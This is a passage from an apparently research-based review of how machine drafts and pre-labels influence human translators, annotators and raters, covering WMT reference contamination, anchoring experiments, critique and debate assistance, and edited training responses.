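In all six comparisons, human translation had the most varied vocabulary, raw machine output the least, and edited text lay in between. Edited texts scored 1% to 5% below human translations for variety, and machine output scored 3% to 11% below. Toral attributes this ranking to priming. Translation systems tend to use the wording that was most frequent in their training data. An editor puts some variety back, but has less reason to search for another word when the draft already contains an acceptable one. The order of nouns,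 verbs and other word classes followed the same pattern in five of the six comparisons, with edited text closer to the source language than human translation was.

Other measures showed a less clear pattern. Edited texts had a smaller share of content words than human translations, but neither edited nor machine text consistently had the smaller share. Edited French subtitles also differed more in length from the English originals than human translations did, the opposite of what priming would predict.

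Each collection also has a flaw. In one, the human translators worked from Czech originals while the machines translated from other languages. In another, professionals did the editing but volunteers may have done the human translation. In the third, the editors started from Google Translate, but the raw machine text came from a better system. Five of the six comparisons also involved light editing, where people change as little as possible. Light editing can't fully explain the vocabulary gap, because the gap was largest in the one collection with full editing. The randomized experiment by Green and colleagues is stronger evidence that drafts influence wording, and Toral describes that influence.

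Daems and colleagues did not find the effect in a 2017 study, which Toral summarizes. They showed translation students Dutch translations of news, some edited from machine output and some produced without it, and the students could not tell which were which. A classifier using 55 linguistic features could not either. Even raw machine output is hard to identify reliably. In *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation*, Fu and Nederhof (2021) trained a language model to separate it from human translation sentence by sentence. The model was right 78% of the time, but it misclassified about a third of the human sentences as machine output.

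These results are compatible because a difference of a few percent can be detectable across a thousand sentences but far too small to identify a single text as edited machine output. A company could therefore measure a loss of variety across its data without knowing which annotators had relied on a draft. The loss of variety is also a concern for other kinds of writing.

### Edited output sold as human translation

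The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks translation systems every year on new texts. The organizers hire agencies to translate the texts from scratch and use the results as references. They forbid the agencies from using machine translation because a reference edited from one system's output keeps much of that system's wording, which biases scores such as BLEU in its favor.

In 2020 an agency broke the rule for English to Czech. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel, who describe the case in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* (2021), became suspicious because an anonymized commercial system, Online-B, had the highest BLEU score of the machine systems, even though human raters had given it only 70.5 out of 100, against 82.8 for a system from Charles University in Prague.

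They compared the two systems document by document. In 104 of 130 documents, the agency's reference was closer to Online-B's output than to the better system's. They also paid two professionals for new translations, which reversed the order of the systems:

| Reference used for BLEU | Online-B | Charles University |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's translation | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| First new translation | 31.1 | 36.5 |
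| Second new translation | 26.4 | 30.2 |

The most direct evidence was the mistakes that the reference shared with Online-B. Both misspelled the company name Endeavor as "Endeavour" and treated a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at someone's mansion as a meal at a nearby restaurant. The agency then admitted that it had used machine translation.

WMT's official ranking was unaffected because its raters judged each translation against the English source, not the reference. They also rated the agency's text above every machine system. In a separate evaluation, judges gave it 8.2 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for the raw draft. The editor had clearly improved the draft but had also introduced some errors. In one sentence, "approximately" 3 billion cubic feet became the "current" 3 billion, which was false. An ordinary quality check would have passed this translation, but the buyer needed an independent human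 translation, and a high quality score could not show that it was one.

The organizers had the same problem in each of the next three years. Akhbardeh, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the 2021 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT21)*, report that a second reference for German and English was edited output from a competing system. The organizers discarded it, and Microsoft paid for a replacement. Kocmi, Bawden and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT22)*, report that native speakers checked a sample of the Ukrainian-to-Czech test and concluded that parts of the test were edited machine output. The translator denied it, and the organizers added about 800 passages from another agency.

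In 2023 the suspect translations were between English and Hebrew, and the agency again insisted that its translators had worked from scratch. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)*, proposed verifying future translations step by step. For Czech to Ukrainian, they had already stopped using an agency and hired two translators directly, and they found no sign of machine translation in their work. The 2022 and 2023 cases remain allegations, which suggests that a buyer may be unable to establish from a finished text whether the translators used machine translation.

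The distortion also affects systems that did not supply the draft. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) simulated edited references with error-free output from systems unrelated to the two being compared. BLEU ranked 73.8% of system pairs in the same order as human raters when it used ordinary references, but only 64.7% when it used the machine-made ones. The figure for COMET, a measure trained on human ratings of translations, fell only from 69.3% to 68.5%.

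Reference translations produced without machine assistance are biased too. Translators working from scratch still follow the source text closely, so their versions favor systems that translate literally. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found that BLEU ranked three very different systems incorrectly with ordinary human translations as references, but correctly with references that people had paraphrased as heavily as possible.

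### When the draft may be better than the reference

All the timing experiments above came before language models took over much of translation, so a vendor can't use them to determine how long it takes to edit a current model's draft. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), which compared translation systems and groups of editors in specialized translation, recorded editing times but could not verify that the editors had made their edits as requested. A vendor timing its annotators also has difficulty verifying that they worked as instructed.

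The quality of machine drafts has changed. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviewed WMT evaluations in which experts marked every error in both human references and machine output. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it ranked first in none of three. Over the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference passages contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. However, in WMT's broader 2024 ranking, which used a different rating method, human references were still in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs.

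ALPAC objected that machine drafts were too poor to be worth correcting. An editor may now get a draft as good as anything they would write, with a few mistakes that are hard to notice, and some of their changes will make it worse. The same can be true for someone editing a chatbot's answer.

Automatic checks do not reliably catch what the editor misses. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to replace names in reference translations with other names of the same kind, such as one painter with another. Even the best of the five reference-based measures they tested scored a translation higher against the false reference than against the correct one 23% of the time. In rankings of nine translation systems, the swapped names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

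## Labels and ratings filled in before the annotator looks

Two experiments compared labels people gave after seeing a model's suggestions to unassisted labels for the same items. One at Meta found almost no effect on overall accuracy. The other, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that suggestions changed the labels a great deal.

### From a score to a ticked box

Meta's annotators judged comments under social media posts. They decided how relevant each comment was to the post, whether it was civil, and which of six qualities it had, such as being funny or asking a meaningful question. Wang and colleagues turned this into eight yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 7B, on answers that people had already given. Pre-filling then worked as follows:

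1. The model reads the post, the comment and one of the questions, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "yes".
2. The software compares the score with a threshold, which Meta set at 0.5. If the score reaches the threshold, the software selects the label in advance.
3. The annotator sees the post and the comment, with the preselected labels and the model's scores beside them.
4. The annotator keeps or changes each answer and submits the job.

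The threshold affects which mistakes the annotator has to catch. If it is low, the software selects many labels that don't apply, and the annotator has to remove them. A high threshold leaves some applicable labels blank, and nothing draws attention to them because a blank box suggests that the label doesn't apply.

The software can log every change, but it's hard to tell from the log whether the model influenced the answers that annotators left unchanged. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, in which experts can see and edit everything the model produces. Its developers can count the edits, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model influenced the answers the experts didn't edit.

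### Meta's production test

Wang and colleagues randomly divided 46 experienced annotators from outside vendors into two equal groups. Both groups worked on the same jobs, but only one saw the model's suggestions. The researchers removed jobs that annotators could not review, which left 1,187. Auditors had already checked these jobs, and the researchers treated the auditors' labels as the correct answers.

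Suggestions saved an average of 3.17 seconds per job, or 12%, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 0.63 to 5.71 seconds). Annotators took longer when their answers differed from the model's, either because the disagreement made them stop and think or because those comments were harder to begin with.

Accuracy rose from 0.963 to 0.965, a difference of roughly 20 answers out of about 9,500. But most of the six qualities are rare, so accuracy can mislead in the same way as percent agreement. Precision and recall are more useful here. Precision is the share of applied labels that were correct, and recall is the share of comments that should have received a label and did.

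For "meaningful question", precision rose from 0.650 to 0.776 and recall from 0.456 to 0.667. For "informative or insightful", precision fell from 0.625 to 0.400 and recall from 0.484 to 0.452. Those figures imply that the assisted group applied the "informative" label about 46% more often but found slightly fewer of the comments that deserved it. Only a few dozen comments may be involved, so some of this could be chance. The published results don't include a comparison of how often the two groups gave the model's answer, which would have been the most direct test of anchoring.

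### Crowd workers and contested themes

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 crowd workers for a much less clear-cut task, labeling quotes from recorded community conversations. The main set was 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccines, with 20 possible themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "basing decisions on data". Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

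One group worked without help. Three others saw themes that GPT-4 had chosen. One saw them as a list of "suggested tags", another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them as highlighted answers in the form itself.

Workers who saw suggestions took longer. Unassisted workers spent 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 seconds for those who saw highlighted answers and 78 to 79 seconds for those who saw a list. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time.

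The labels changed a lot. The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the workers also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree:

| Agreement required | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The overlap was high in all three displays, including the one that disclosed the use of AI. Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, when the answers were already highlighted.

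Schroeder and colleagues then measured how good GPT-4 would look if a researcher treated each set of human labels as the truth. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unassisted labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a list. Llama 3.1, an open model, scored 0.44 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

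The findings also changed. "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccine decisions when annotators worked without suggestions, with 4 occurrences, but it rose to 19 and tied for second place when they saw GPT-4's list. A health department reading the assisted labels could reasonably conclude that its statistics were persuading people.

The workers apparently kept reading. About 12% of their answers to the built-in comprehension questions were wrong, and the rate did not change significantly when suggestions were present. Most assisted groups also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

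### A rough estimate of adoption

A simple model helps with reading the overlap figures. Suppose people adopt a share a of their labels from the suggestion, and the rest match it at the rate q at which unassisted labels match it by chance or by honest agreement. Then:

overlap = a + (1 − a)q

With q = 0.40, an overlap of 0.81 gives a = (0.81 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.68, and an overlap of 0.87 gives about 0.78. The results look as if the majority had taken roughly 70% to 80% of its labels from GPT-4. This is only an illustration, and Schroeder and colleagues make no such estimate. "Adopting" a label could mean copying it without thought, or noticing a theme in the quote only after GPT-4 had pointed it out.

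The figure also describes majority votes, which can exaggerate a change in individual behavior. If five people each independently choose a suggested theme 45% of the time, a majority will choose it 41% of the time. If each person's rate rises to 70%, the majority's rises to 84%. The same formula implies that each person would then be adopting only about 45% of the suggestions. Real votes are less independent, because some themes are obvious to everyone, but a moderate influence on each annotator can still produce a large shift in the final labels.

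### Why the two experiments disagree

Meta's result does not rule out substantial anchoring. Unassisted annotators matched the auditors' answer 96% of the time, and Meta had trained the model on labels for the same task, so people and model would probably have agreed on most answers without pre-labels. If q were 0.95, overlap could rise by only five points even if annotators adopted every suggestion. In the New York conversations q was 0.40, and people who followed GPT-4 had to depart from what the crowd would otherwise have chosen.

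GPT-4 had no training on the New York themes. It received the instructions and produced one list per quote. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other (F1 of 0.62) than either did with unassisted people. The models may share an interpretation of themes like "health education and support" that most people don't have. Workers who saw the suggestions moved toward that interpretation.

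The choice of reference labels matters just as much. Meta compared both groups with labels that auditors had settled beforehand, so copied mistakes counted as errors. The F1 calculation for the New York quotes used the assisted workers' own labels as the reference, so any mistake they copied from GPT-4 counted in its favor. Schroeder and colleagues did this deliberately, to show what happens when a company tests a model against labels that people produced by reviewing that model's output. But without an outside standard, their experiment can't establish whether the workers were right to follow GPT-4. The unassisted workers often disagreed among themselves and may well have left out themes that were present.

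Meta's annotators also had training and experience in the task. Expertise probably helps, but it gives limited protection against wrong suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a label and it was wrong, crowd workers answered incorrectly 75.5% of the time and tutors 66%. Without suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly, and participants made fewer mistakes on the same questions.

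### Critiques shown to raters

A model can also help a rater without filling in the answer. For the two landlord emails, the screen might show a comment that the tenancy law cited in email A does not exist, rather than a preselected "B is better". The rater can check the comment by looking up the law, but has nothing comparable to look up for the bare verdict.

OpenAI tested comments of this kind with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers needed errors in known locations, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Models caught far more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

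In another part of the study, contractors began with CriticGPT's comments already in the form. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added new ones. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own reviews but more than unassisted reviews, so the contractors left in some of CriticGPT's false complaints.

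In the test most relevant to training data, CriticGPT reported problems in answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", and another person reviewed each flagged answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of cases, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who worked without critiques gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reviewers may have believed some false complaints. Still, it suggests that unassisted raters had overlooked quite a few real problems.

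These models are now obsolete. Newer ones are much better at finding bugs, but their answers may be harder to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models became better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticize.

Some preference data already comes from people who consult models. The annotator guideline for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, includes passages on using language models and web search. When the developers had models do the same labeling, they removed the passages about language models from the guideline. A preference label made under such a guideline could range from a rater's own choice, with one fact checked, to one copied from a chatbot.

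### Evidence without a verdict

The best comparison of different kinds of help comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. For each sentence, a fact-checking model had searched the web, selected quotations, written out its reasoning and given a verdict. Because these parts were separate, the researchers could show different ones to different groups.

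They concentrated on 280 sentences about which the model was unsure. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them, so anyone who followed it blindly would do badly. They then looked at raters' accuracy separately for sentences where the verdict was right and sentences where it was wrong:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
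| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

Raters who saw the full output did best when the model was right, but their accuracy dropped when it was wrong, and overall they were not significantly more accurate than unassisted raters. Adding a confidence score did not solve the problem, even though the scores were fairly reliable and the instructions warned that the model could be mistaken. Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Quotations save raters from searching but leave the judgment to them, and can be useful even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

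By a later round, the raters had more practice and their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them significantly worse than raters with no assistance. A vendor that tests a display on new annotators could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about experienced ones.

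Evidence suits factual questions best. A search result can settle whether a tenancy law exists, but many preference judgments depend on questions it can't settle, such as whether email B is too blunt for a tenant who wants to stay on good terms with the landlord.

Another way to avoid giving raters a single verdict is to show them the best case for each side. Jain and colleagues tried this with two outputs that argued for opposite conclusions. Raters seemed to ignore the outputs, since they were about as accurate as with no help. The model had no training in arguing both sides, and the display contained twice as much text as any other.

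Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had better results with shorter arguments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In their experiments, 507 human judges answered questions about unfamiliar science and technology. A judge first chose between two statements, then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one statement, accuracy did not change meaningfully (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

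The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would give 50% and the debate group started below that. The single adviser also defended the false statement as often as the true one. A model used for pre-labeling should be right much more often, so the experiment tests how well people resist bad arguments and doesn't predict label quality. It is unclear whether any leading developer has raters work this way, since according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using debate or similar oversight methods in production.

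### Answering before the suggestion appears

The surest way to preserve a person's judgment is to record it before showing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, used this order to avoid anchoring. Psychologists have long used the same order to study advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the participant answers and states a level of confidence, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer.

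The method produces an unassisted label and a model-assisted label for every item. It also allows a direct measure of the suggestion's pull:

switch rate = answers changed to match the suggestion / first answers that differed from it

If an annotator's first answer differs from the model's on 50 items and their final answer matches the model's on 20 of those, the switch rate is 0.40. If an expert has also labeled the items, the vendor can check how many of the 20 changes were improvements.

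WhoSaidIt found some errors in the human labels. Annotators had missed that the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") suggested the speaker was vegetarian, but the model caught it. An expert reviewed only a subset of items chosen for disagreement, which is much cheaper than reviewing everything twice.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which asking people for an initial decision reduced overreliance on AI. But the annotator then has to label the item unassisted and review the suggestion as well, so pre-filling no longer saves time. People may also answer carelessly at first if they know that help is coming. For a large project, it may be more practical to ask for an initial decision only on a sample, or to withhold suggestions on randomly chosen items, which also makes it possible to correct the overall results.

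### Planting wrong suggestions

A cheaper check is to insert suggestions the vendor knows are wrong and see who accepts them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 annotators, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each annotator saw ten tables. The researchers scored only the last seven, which included four wrong suggestions.

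How often people noticed an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that appeared in the right place but broke one of the rules for what to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A vendor that plants only obvious errors will therefore overestimate how well its annotators catch the difficult ones. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so people may have missed some errors because the tables were hard rather than because of anchoring.

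Planted errors did not make annotators more vigilant. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half the annotators and all right for the other half, but the two groups performed about the same afterward. The experiment did not test whether telling people about the errors they had missed would help, though that seems likely to do more than showing them errors without comment.

Beck and colleagues also tested a bonus for the most accurate 10% of annotators, which made no real difference. Requiring half the annotators to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion had a small effect. These annotators rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also changed fewer correct figures, and accuracy hardly changed. The requirement would do more harm where suggestions are mostly wrong.

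Annotators' attitudes toward AI mattered more than any of these changes. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, and those who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. More than half of the scored suggestions in this test were wrong, which favored skeptics. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same skepticism could lead people to change many correct labels to wrong ones.

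### When following the model improves the label

Anchoring lowers quality only if the person would otherwise have given a better answer. Across all the sentences in the Google DeepMind study, the fact-checking model was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. If the raters had accepted all of the model's verdicts, the accuracy of their labels would have risen by more than 12 percentage points.

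People are also not very good at choosing when to disagree with AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to remove one. More detailed displays changed how often participants followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

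A similar argument applies to matters of opinion when the goal is to know what a group thinks on average. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat the group's average as an unknown quantity and compare ways of estimating it. The expected squared error of an average of k estimates is:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here V is the variance of a single estimate and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Suppose 30% of women would call a comment toxic. If one randomly chosen woman answers 0 or 1, her answer is an unbiased estimate of that share, but its expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model that always estimates 55% is biased, but its squared error is smaller, at 0.25² = 0.0625. Averaging the answers of at least four women would give a lower expected error than the model's. In a test on 120 online comments, Amin and colleagues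 found that one model estimate of women's average judgment was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

The main objection also follows from the formula, because adding annotators shrinks only the last of its three terms. If five people see the same suggestion and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.7, averaging their answers reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.3 independent answers would. Any bias in the suggestion remains no matter how many annotators the company hires.

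The direction of that bias depends on the model. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets, 43% of which were hateful according to the reference labels. One model labeled 75% of the tweets hateful, and another labeled 71%. The third labeled exactly 43% hateful, but only because the 32% of hateful tweets it missed were offset by the 24% of harmless tweets it flagged. On tweets about abortion, where 67.5% opposed it, the three models labeled only 28% to 44% as opposed and too many as neutral. These models are far weaker than current ones, and Kotte tested them without human reviewers. But if annotators adopt most of the labels they see, a vendor that switches models partway through a project could change its annotators' apparent opinions even if the annotators stay the same.

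If annotators always follow the model, their labels also can't be better than the model's. Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by accepting the model's verdict where it was confident and giving the remaining sentences to people who saw its evidence but not its verdict. Some of those people had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may have contributed. The annotators could improve on the model only because they made different mistakes from it. For preference labels, Jain and colleagues note, people are more accurate than a model by definition, because the label is supposed to record what people prefer.

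## Model drafts that people edit into training responses

When a task calls for a written answer instead of a label, a model can draft the full answer, and the annotator decides sentence by sentence what to keep. Developers use the edited text as a demonstration, as the preferred response in a preference pair, or both.

### From draft to training data

For the landlord email, the work might go like this:

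1. The annotator writes or receives the prompt asking for the email.
2. A model drafts a reply. It is often a recent version of the model that the developer is training.
3. The annotator revises the draft. They might cut an invented tenancy law, add a deadline for repayment, and keep everything else.
4. The revised email goes through the usual review and, once accepted, joins the training data.

If the edited email becomes a demonstration, the developer trains the model to produce all of it, including the sentences the annotator didn't change. If the edited email is paired with the draft as preference data, the reward model learns to score the edited version higher. No one has to compare the two, because the developer assumes the edit was an improvement.

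Correcting a model's own draft keeps the training text close to what the model would have written anyway, which narrows the gap between the text it learns from and the text it later produces. *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a paper about linking two language models, gives this reasoning for math word problems. Claude made the corrections in that project, but the same reasoning applies to corrections by people. To keep the corrector's writing to a minimum, the researchers are working on a version in which Claude fixes a single error and the model being trained rewrites everything after it, so that more than 95% of the training text is the model's own.

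### Meta's test on questions about pictures

Wang and colleagues at Meta measured how model drafts affect annotators' answers. Normally, annotators look at a picture, write a question about it and answer it. Meta used these questions and answers to fine-tune the version of Llama 3 that accepts images.

The researchers took 714 images from earlier jobs and fixed the questions in advance, so that two groups of 10 annotators would answer the same ones. One group worked without model help. The other had a button that sent the question to a Llama 3 checkpoint and displayed the model's answer above the box for their own. Under the guidelines, they were to use the model's answer as a starting point and not copy and paste it.

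Auditors compared the two answers to each question without knowing which group had written which. They judged the answers on helpfulness and on honesty, which here meant factual accuracy. In each cell below, the first figure is for annotators with drafts and the second is for those without. The percentages show how often auditors preferred each group's answers, and the rest were ties.

| Type of question | Number | Words | More helpful | More honest | Seconds |
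|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 494 | 49 / 38 | 25% / 25% | 17% / 14% | 444 / 389 |
| Creative | 45 | 43 / 43 | 48% / 20% | 5% / 0% | 335 / 484 |
| Text in the image | 45 | 43 / 27 | 31% / 11% | 31% / 13% | 289 / 156 |
| Object recognition | 44 | 59 / 33 | 37% / 17% | 7% / 30% | 443 / 213 |
| Scene understanding | 40 | 90 / 49 | 11% / 18% | 13% / 47% | 551 / 244 |
| Suggestions | 46 | 79 / 35 | 16% / 27% | 7% / 14% | 490 / 268 |
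| All | 714 | 53 / 38 | 26% / 23% | 16% / 16% | 436 / 354 |

Answers written with drafts were 39% longer and took 23% more time. The overall gain in helpfulness comes to about 22 answers out of 714, which could easily be chance, and the gain in honesty to about two. (The assisted group did write about 13% more words per minute, so a vendor that measured output in words would have recorded a productivity gain.)

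Honesty fell sharply in some categories, though the averages don't show it. On scene understanding, auditors found the unassisted answer more accurate 47% of the time and the assisted one 13% of the time. The gap was similar for object recognition. These categories are small, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found that annotators had kept invented details from the model's drafts in their own answers.

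Some of the loss may be due to length. If each detail has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 details has a 74% chance of being free of errors, and one with 20 has a 54% chance. An annotator who keeps more of a draft has to check more claims to stay equally accurate.

Checking also explains much of the extra time. The drafts were often three to five paragraphs long, and annotators had to read them, verify them and shorten them to about 50 words. Annotators were faster with a draft only on creative questions, such as requests for a slogan or a short poem, which involve few facts to verify. These questions also had the largest gain in helpfulness.

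In feedback collected by their vendor, the annotators said the drafts relieved the fatigue of starting from nothing many times a day and raised points they hadn't thought of. They particularly valued help with identifying plants and landmarks. This is a concern given the result for object recognition, because someone who needs a model to name a plant is poorly placed to notice when the name is wrong.

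The time penalty might shrink in regular use. These annotators were using the tool for the first time, and the ban on copying presumably made them rephrase sentences they could have kept. A current model would also invent fewer details. Meta published no comparison of models trained on the two sets of answers, so we don't know whether the remaining errors harmed training.

### What developers have published

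*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the same family of models, says that drafts increased the volume and efficiency of annotation and improved its quality. It gives no figures, however, and the published measurements show slower work. The report doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment, because Meta's annotators worked with checkpoints that were regularly replaced by better ones, and they may have become faster with practice.

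For ordinary text conversations, Meta added editing to the preference task. An annotator chose the better of two responses and could then improve it, which produced a ranking of three:

edited > chosen > rejected

That gives the reward model up to three pairs to learn from instead of one. Annotators could rewrite a response themselves or tell the model what was wrong and have it revise its own answer, so an "edited" response may contain no sentence written by a person. Meta reports that "a portion" of the preference data included edits, but does not say how large that portion was or how many of the edits people typed themselves.

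To train Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine, Meta had annotators compare two candidate messages at each step and edit one if both had major problems. The model then continued the conversation from the corrected message, which kept early mistakes from spoiling later steps. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have less to fix. For questions about images, Meta made it optional for annotators to correct inaccuracies in the response they preferred, because requiring it would have reduced the number of comparisons.

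Edited responses were probably a small part of what Llama 3 learned to imitate. Most of its fine-tuning data came from models, and human annotations made up only 2.4% of the multilingual portion. For each prompt from annotators, the model typically generated 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best. People's edits could still influence which answers were picked, because they had helped train the reward model.

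For a public dataset described in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA had one group of annotators write feedback on responses and a separate group edit them. Three to five people each wrote 2 to 10 sentences about a response, and NVIDIA kept the three pieces of feedback whose overall judgments agreed most. The editors then received this feedback and revised the response. The vendors, Scale AI and Translated, prohibited the use of language models and took measures to prevent it. This process produced 14,461 edited responses.

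At first, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. NVIDIA treated these as bad edits and had the tasks redone. Bad edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, while good ones lengthened them by 33, and the researchers suspect that some editors were deleting text because it is easier than writing it. But requiring editors to follow the feedback also meant that they were not supposed to fix real problems the critics had missed, so the edits mostly reflect the critics' judgment.

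*Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (2025), the technical report on a small open reasoning model, uses "annotator" to mean a model, rather than a person, that wrote responses to the fine-tuning prompts. The developers compared two of these annotators, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, found little difference in the results, and chose gpt-oss-120b because it needed less computing power.

These accounts do not show how common editing is in frontier training in late 2026. The Llama 3 report describes the procedure but not the quantities. Outsiders cannot work out from Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5 how much of the model's preference data people edited.

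### What an edit records

A fresh answer gives the model one good response to learn from, while an edit also shows where a particular response went wrong and how a person corrected it. If the annotator deletes only the sentence about the invented tenancy law from the landlord email, the two versions form an unusually informative pair because nothing else differs. When an annotator chooses between two independent emails, the reward model needs many comparisons to learn whether the invented law, the tone or the length determined the choice. Both emails may also be bad, in which case the preferred one is a poor example to follow.

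For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired professional writers to edit paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The writers largely agreed on what was wrong, and the researchers sorted the faults into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. Other experts mostly preferred the writers' edited versions, which supports the assumption that the edit is better than the draft, at least when the editor is a professional.

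A follow-up paper, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), used 1,282 of these before-and-after pairs to train and test reward models for writing quality. The best model agreed with human judgments 74% of the time on a set of 4,729 comparisons. Leading general-purpose models at the time, without this training, did little better than chance. The researchers also used the individual edits to train a model that finds a weak passage, proposes a replacement and assembles the revised paragraph.

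An edit does not record the reason for a change, so two projects used models to infer part of the reasoning. The writers had not explained their preferences to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write explanations, guided by five examples from two professional writers. NVIDIA asked its editors for a short summary of their changes, then used a Llama model to decide which points of feedback each summary covered, and discarded the points it did not cover.

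An edited response also omits most of what the draft left out. If the draft asks politely for the deposit but doesn't mention that the landlord has missed a legal deadline for returning it, the annotator may polish the wording and submit it. The email reads well, and nothing marks the gap, just as nothing marks an object that a detector missed. An annotator writing from scratch might have begun with the deadline. Drafts can also prevent omissions, as Meta's annotators reported, so the effect depends on whether the model or the person is more likely to think of the important point.

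Overused patterns that are harmless in any one answer are also hard for annotators to catch, because someone who sees a single "I'm sorry" has little reason to delete it. In early rounds of training Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies across its data, which was mostly model-generated. It dealt with these by applying rules to the whole dataset.

When NVIDIA trained a model to imitate its human editors, the model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. The editors hadn't done this, but they had kept most of the original wording. The researchers believe the model learned to copy drafts because this was an easy way to match most of the words in the edited versions. NVIDIA solved the problem with further training, in which a reward model scored good edits above both bad edits and unchanged copies.

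The finished system then wrote, criticized and edited answers to about 22,000 prompts, and NVIDIA fine-tuned other models on the results. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a model grades answers to difficult prompts. People had written the feedback and edits the system learned from, but they wrote none of the answers in this new dataset.

### When a draft is too good or too bad to edit

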